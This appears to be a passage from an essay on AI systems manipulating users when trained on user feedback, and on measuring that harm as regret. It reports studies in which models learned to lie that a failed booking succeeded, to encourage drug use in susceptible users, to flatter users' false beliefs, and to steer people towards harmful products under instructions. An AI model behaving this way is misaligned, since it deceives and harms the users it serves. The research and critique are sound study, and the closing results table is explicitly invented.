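Users' ratings are free and plentiful, so developers of language models have a practical reason to care about this problem. Users rate a reply after the model has given it, so the model can influence the rating. The simulated recommender that shifted its users' tastes shows what can result. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect in conversation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model for its time, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down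 ratings from users simulated by other language models.

In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket but the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model reported it, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, the model acted as a therapist, and some users rated it highly for encouraging habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A model that can identify susceptible users avoids most of the trade-off in Armstrong and Mindermann's example, where the AI has to weigh a small chance of a large gain against a probable loss.

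Adding safety data did little to stop the harmful therapy, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, but it improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Williams and colleagues also used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead.

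The main weakness of this evidence is its reliance on simulated users. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models are more sycophantic than the real people they talk to, but less sycophantic than simulated users, whose approval may therefore be too easy to win. At least one result did carry over to people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained a Llama model to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. Its pitches then beat the original model's about 56% of the time, both with simulated customers and with real participants. The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, a much smaller effect than in the therapy experiment. When the same model learned to write popular social media posts, however, its rate of disinformation fell.

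*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains when training will make a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. In the standard mathematical description, training multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The learned reward is $r$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favors high-reward responses. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief half the time, and the reward is 1 for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. Agreement rises to 73% with $\beta = 1$ and to 95% with $\beta = 3$. If the model initially agrees only 1% of the time, agreement rises to 2.7% with $\beta = 1$.

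More generally, light training increases agreement if agreeing replies have a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing replies to keep agreement from increasing. Like the other repairs, this one depends on an assumption, which is that the developer can identify which beliefs are false.

Human ratings don't always favour agreement by much. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons between replies. In one set, the preferred reply was more agreeable than the other in 35.5% of comparisons and less agreeable in 24.9%. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right. Training on human preferences therefore needn't produce flattery, and the result depends heavily on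 who gives the ratings and what they are rating.

Ratings from ordinary users have caused problems in deployed systems, though. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta chatbot trained partly on a prediction of whether users would respond with a heart (a "Love reaction"). In a live test, the version with the most weight on this prediction received 28% more Love reactions than the version without it. Its tone also became more positive and bubbly. When the researchers pushed the training too far, models began ending conversations with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!"

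As the weight on Love reactions increased, the model scored lower on helpfulness, as measured by a reward model trained on expert judgements. An evaluator who presumes that people want what they react to with a heart would conclude that the training made the chatbot better, while one who presumes that they want what the experts called helpful would conclude that it made the chatbot worse.

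## Experiments on people

Researchers have also measured how AI systems influence real people. They rarely express their results as regret, although some of their data allow a rough calculation of it.

### A right answer chosen in advance

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three decisions each. About half chose products: a fitness tracker, a weight-loss supplement and an online clothes shop. The others chose how to cope with emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Participants read a short paragraph about an imaginary person's needs and took that person's point of view.

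Each decision had four options, one designed to be the best and three designed to be harmful. The harmful products were one that resembled an online scam, one that was over budget, and a cheap one that came with a subscription. Participants rated every option from 1 to 10, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

All the agents ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since replaced. A neutral agent tried to help. A manipulative agent had instructions to subtly steer people away from the best option. It would earn 100 points if the person ended up preferring one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and 0 for the best one. A third agent had the same goal plus a list of psychological tactics, such as guilt trips and false urgency.

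Sabour and colleagues treated a participant's highest-rated option as their choice. The table shows how those choices changed.

| Decision and agent | Moved to the best option | Kept the best option | Kept a harmful option | Moved to a harmful option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products, neutral | 31.7% | 16.7% | 23.3% | 28.3% |
| Products, manipulative | 5.3% | 9.6% | 23.7% | 61.4% |
| Products, manipulative with tactics | 4.4% | 11.4% | 24.6% | 59.6% |
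| Emotional, neutral | 28.2% | 37.6% | 21.4% | 12.8% |
| Emotional, manipulative | 11.7% | 25.2% | 20.7% | 42.3% |
| Emotional, manipulative with tactics | 13.0% | 26.8% | 18.7% | 41.5% |

The last column includes people who switched from one harmful option to another, so not all of them ended up worse off. The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8% for the manipulative and neutral agents in the product decisions, but the results section and the detailed tables both give the figures above. Giving the manipulative agent a list of tactics made no detectable difference to these choices. Most participants called the agents helpful. In the product decisions, 13% of those who talked to the manipulative agent without the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% of those whose agent had them.

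The presumed reward is the experimenters' judgement of which option is best. If that option is worth 1 and the others 0, adding the last two columns gives a crude regret figure. People ended up with a harmful product in about 52% of decisions after talking to the neutral agent and 85% after talking to the manipulative one, so average regret rises from 0.52 to 0.85. In the emotional decisions, it rises from 0.34 to 0.63. These figures are approximate because participants could give two options the same rating.

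The experiment's baseline is a helpful AI rather than no AI. The average rating of the best product rose from 6.22 to 7.22 among people who talked to the neutral agent and fell from 6.41 to 5.81 among those who talked to the manipulative one. These changes differ by 1.6 points, of which 1 point comes from the rise in the neutral group. A group that rated the options twice without talking to any agent would have shown how much of the increase in regret came from harm by the manipulative agent and how much from missing the neutral agent's help.

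Even in these simple cases, someone could dispute the presumed reward. The imaginary buyer of the fitness tracker has an iPhone and a budget of \$150. The supposedly best tracker costs \$140 but works best with Android phones. One of the harmful options works smoothly with both kinds of phone, measures more and has a slightly higher customer rating, but costs \$160. An agent that recommended this tracker might have helped a buyer who didn't mind going \$10 over budget.

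### Influence in either direction

Experimenters can avoid this kind of dispute by trying to persuade different people in opposite directions and counting how many change their opinions. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each participant gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, a pair of investment funds or a pair of health supplements. They then learned more about the subject and gave their opinion again.

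A control group learned by turning over on-screen cards that favoured one side. The other two groups talked to Gemini 3 Pro, a since-superseded Google model, which also argued for one side. The experimenters instructed Gemini to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear, with one of these groups. With the other, it had the same goal but no such instructions, and they told it not to deceive anyone.

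Participants could then act on their opinions, sometimes in ways that seemed to cost them money. They could donate part of their bonus to a campaign, stake a bonus on their chosen mix of funds, or give up part of a bonus for a trial of a supplement. The experimenters explained afterwards that the campaigns, funds and supplements were all fictitious.

The percentages below come from the published counts. An opinion "flipped" if someone who had leaned the other way crossed the midpoint of the scale. It "strengthened" if someone who was neutral or already agreed moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

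| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a goal only | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: opinion flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: opinion strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: opinion flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: opinion strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
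| Finance: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: opinion flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: opinion strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

Gemini changed opinions about policies and funds clearly more often than the cards did. Its effects on behaviour were smaller, and only the differences in petitions and staked bonuses were statistically significant. On health, Gemini without the manipulative instructions strengthened people's opinions less often than the cards did.

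None of these results depends on an assumed reward. If someone preferred the safer fund and Gemini persuaded them to put most of their money in the riskier one, that counts as influence whether or not the riskier fund suits them. Every figure in the table would be the same if the values of the funds were reversed, so the figures can't show whether anyone was worse off, or whether Gemini persuaded people through manipulation or good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call what they measured "persuasive efficacy".

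In the policy conversations, manipulative techniques appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when it had instructions to manipulate and 8.8% when it didn't, yet the two versions changed people's opinions about equally often. Another language model identified the techniques, and it matched human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult cases, so the exact rates are uncertain. But if the difference is anywhere near this large, the number of manipulative remarks in a conversation is a poor predictor of its effect.

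The baseline cards were also one-sided, so the comparison measures how much more a conversation influences people than a one-sided card does. In the health study, the cards carried enthusiastic or critical reviews from supposed users and changed more opinions than the cards on the other two subjects did. This may partly explain Gemini's weak results in that study.

An evaluator would have to add a reward to calculate regret. British participants read that £1,000 in the safer fund might gain £80 in a good year or lose £20 in a bad one, while the riskier fund might gain or lose £250. Suppose the reward is the expected return over one year, and a good year has probability $p$. The expected return is then $80p - 20(1-p) = 100p - 20$ for the safer fund and $250p - 250(1-p) = 500p - 250$ for the riskier one. The two are equal when $p$ is 0.575.

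If good and bad years are equally likely, the safer fund is worth £30 and the riskier one £0, so a person loses £6 if Gemini persuades them to move £200 into the riskier fund. If three years in four are good, the funds are worth £55 and £125, and the same move gains £14. Even people who care only about returns could therefore disagree about which persuasion was harmful. The published counts also combine participants steered towards the safer fund with those steered towards the riskier one. If Gemini had moved equal numbers of people by the same amount in each direction, their average regret would have stayed the same even though Gemini had influenced all of them.

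### Letting people judge for themselves

The reward could instead come from the participants' own ratings. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, people who discussed products with the manipulative agent initially rated the best option 6.41 on average and the promoted option 5.54, so switching from the best option to the promoted one would lower the reward by 0.87 points. After the conversation, the average ratings were 5.81 and 7.04, so the same switch would raise it by 1.23 points.

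On average, the experimenters' verdict holds under the participants' earlier ratings but reverses under their later ones. For an individual participant, though, switching from their first choice to anything they had rated lower is a loss by their own earlier ratings, even if the experimenters consider the new option best. Participants changed their choice in 60% of the product decisions with the neutral agent and 67% of those with the manipulative one, so if every change counts equally, the neutral agent looks nearly as harmful.

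The size of each change also matters. An evaluator could measure it as regret by taking the highest rating a participant gave before the conversation and subtracting the rating they gave at that time to the option they finally chose. Sabour and colleagues collected these ratings but published only the averages. This measure would still count some good advice as harmful. For example, if the neutral agent told a participant about a subscription fee they had overlooked, their second rating would be better informed than their first, but switching to an option they had first rated lower would still count as regret.

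*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025 to find out how often Claude might lead people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Language models classified and summarised the conversations to protect users' privacy.

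A person's values are seldom clear from a single conversation, so Sharma and colleagues looked for signs such as regret. In 0.018% of conversations, or roughly 270 in the sample, users seemed to have acted against their values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then came back to say it hadn't sounded like them or that they should have trusted their intuition. In another 0.048%, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, and some had ended relationships or confronted people as a result. Most of these users expressed no regret.

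Measuring harm by expressed regret relies on the later self's judgement, as the final reward did for Bob and his conspiracy videos. This measure identifies the badly worded message to a former partner but misses most of the conspiracy theories, because the people who came to believe them still do. Sharma and colleagues avoid this problem by judging beliefs on their accuracy and using the person's own values only for judgements and actions.

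Users' ratings were also an unreliable sign of whether they had been misled. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which users had acted against their values had a much lower share.

Sharma and colleagues think their figures probably underestimate the problem, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back to say so. That seems right, although expressed regret can also overstate the problem. Someone whose honest message ended a relationship may wish they hadn't sent it, even if it was the best message they could have written at the time.

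An evaluator can't compute regret from these conversations because there was no comparison group. Nobody knows what the users would have written without Claude, and some might have sent something worse. The evaluator would also need to know how much each possible message was worth to the user.

### How far to trust an earlier answer

An evaluator who prefers people's earlier answers has to assume that those answers still hold when the AI acts. *PRISM-X* offers some indirect evidence about this. It went back to 530 people in 52 countries who had rated AI replies two years earlier. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which, including versions of a Llama model trained on the old ratings. People preferred these versions to the generic one.

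The old ratings therefore probably still held some information about what people liked. But a model trained on everyone's ratings did almost as well as one adapted to each person's own, so the result is better evidence about shared tastes than about whether any one person's tastes had stayed the same. The trained models were also more flattering, which may explain part of their appeal. The experiment also doesn't measure how tastes change without AI, because AI use grew rapidly over those two years and no group stayed away from it.

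The presumed reward here is each person's current rating, and the baseline is the generic model. Participants picked a favourite from the four opening replies and later rated all four conversations from 0 to 100. An evaluator could therefore calculate the regret of the early choice as the highest rating minus the early favourite's rating, which would again judge the choice by the person's later preferences.

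Researchers could instead ask people directly whether their old answers still hold, but the question itself may encourage them to say yes. When people see an old answer, agreeing with it takes less effort than thinking the matter through again, and they may want to appear consistent. A broad wish, such as wanting AI to be truthful, is also easy to endorse two years later. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues showed that specific choices are less stable. Researchers could measure the effect of a reminder by showing a random half of participants their old answers and asking the other half to answer afresh before their old and new answers are compared.

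The first answer also depends on how someone asks for it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried to change people's stated preferences without changing what they value. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI on people's judgements.) They taught participants a driving game in which each move loses 1 point, each coin earns 1 and reaching the destination earns 50. Participants then compared pairs of short paths.

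Suppose a vehicle starts five moves from its destination. One path goes three moves in the wrong direction and collects a coin, for a total of −2 points. The other goes three moves in the right direction, for a total of −3. Two people who both want a high score may still prefer different paths. One who adds up the points so far will prefer the first, while one who considers how well the vehicle was driven will prefer the second, which has a regret of 0 compared with 5 for the first.

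The researchers tried to get people to answer based on either points or regret. Showing people each path's points or regret worked in both cases, with about 40 people in each group. Teaching people to calculate one of these numbers also worked, with 10 people in each group. In a different game, those who had learned to add up points still did so, but those who had learned to calculate regret answered much like the control group. The researchers suspect that the lessons had tired the regret group.

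The wording of the question also had some effect. People asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" relied significantly more on the points collected than the control group, who were asked "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path showed better decision-making moved answers slightly towards regret, but not significantly. In a version of the game with random events, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes significantly moved people towards the regret model instead. Each of these groups had only 9 or 10 people, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain.

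The presumed reward in this experiment is unusually secure because the researchers taught it to the participants. The researchers can calculate the regret of any path exactly, but they instead report how well each model predicted people's answers, compared with the control group, and how well an AI drove after learning from those answers. They score the driving from 0, for moving at random, to 1, for driving perfectly. Subtracting the score from 1 gives the AI driver's normalised regret, not that of the people who gave the answers.

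Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see these methods as a way to collect better data and assume that the underlying reward stays the same. That assumption is plausible for people who have just learned the rules of a game, but less certain for a saver who had never thought about tobacco until they read about it in a questionnaire. The evaluator's questions might change what the saver wants, or at least what they say they want, before the AI has said anything. If two wordings of a question lead to different values for the funds, the same purchase will have a different regret under each wording.

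### A study that would estimate regret

Researchers could combine parts of these experiments into a study that does estimate regret. They might begin by asking 900 savers, before any contact with the AI being tested, how they weigh returns, risk and ethical concerns such as tobacco when they invest. A random half would get a different wording, and everyone would answer a few questions twice, to show how much the answers vary without any persuasion. The savers would also say which fund they would buy that day.

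A week later, the researchers would divide them at random into three groups of 300. All three would see the same funds and factsheets and have the same amount of time. One group would have no AI, one would talk to an AI adviser instructed to help, and one would talk to an AI adviser instructed to sell fund C. The group without an AI would provide the inaction baseline that Sabour and colleagues lacked. Its factsheets wouldn't contain arguments for one side, as the cards used by Akbulut and colleagues did.

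Each saver would then invest £50 that they could otherwise keep, with a payout that depended on the fund. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers talk people into real losses, so the researchers could pay everyone at the end as if they had bought the fund that paid the most. They wouldn't tell savers this beforehand, so savers would still believe their choice mattered when they made it.

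Finally, everyone would answer the original questions again. The control group, which had no AI, would show how savers' preferences change without one, including any effect of the questionnaire. The researchers would commit in advance to calculating regret under several rewards, including savers' initial and final stated preferences.

The results below are invented. The regret columns apply the same values for funds A, B and C to every saver, whereas a real study would use each saver's own answers.

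| Group | Bought A, B and C | Regret if savers want returns (10, 7, 2) | Regret if savers avoid tobacco (3, 10, 2) | Regret under tastes acquired from the sales adviser (5, 4, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40%, 40%, 20% | 2.8 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Helpful adviser | 60%, 30%, 10% | 1.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| Sales adviser | 20%, 30%, 50% | 4.9 | 5.4 | 2.8 |

For savers who want returns, the sales adviser increases average regret by 2.1 and the helpful adviser reduces it by 1.1. With 300 people in each group, the margin of error on the first figure would be about ±0.5, small enough to detect an effect of that size. For savers who avoid tobacco, both advisers increase regret, because the helpful one steered people towards fund A without asking about their ethical concerns. The sales adviser reduces regret by 1.6 if regret is measured by the tastes people acquired from that adviser.

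The researchers would publish all these figures, with separate results for savers who had planned to buy each fund, so that gains for some didn't hide losses for others. They would recalculate regret using each wording of the questions and each of the repeated answers. If the sales adviser's effect changed from harmful to helpful depending on the wording, the study wouldn't support a conclusion either way. If the adviser looked harmful under both wordings when judged by savers' first answers, but helpful when judged by their later ones, it had probably changed what they said they wanted. The second answers from the group without an AI would show how much of that change would have happened anyway.
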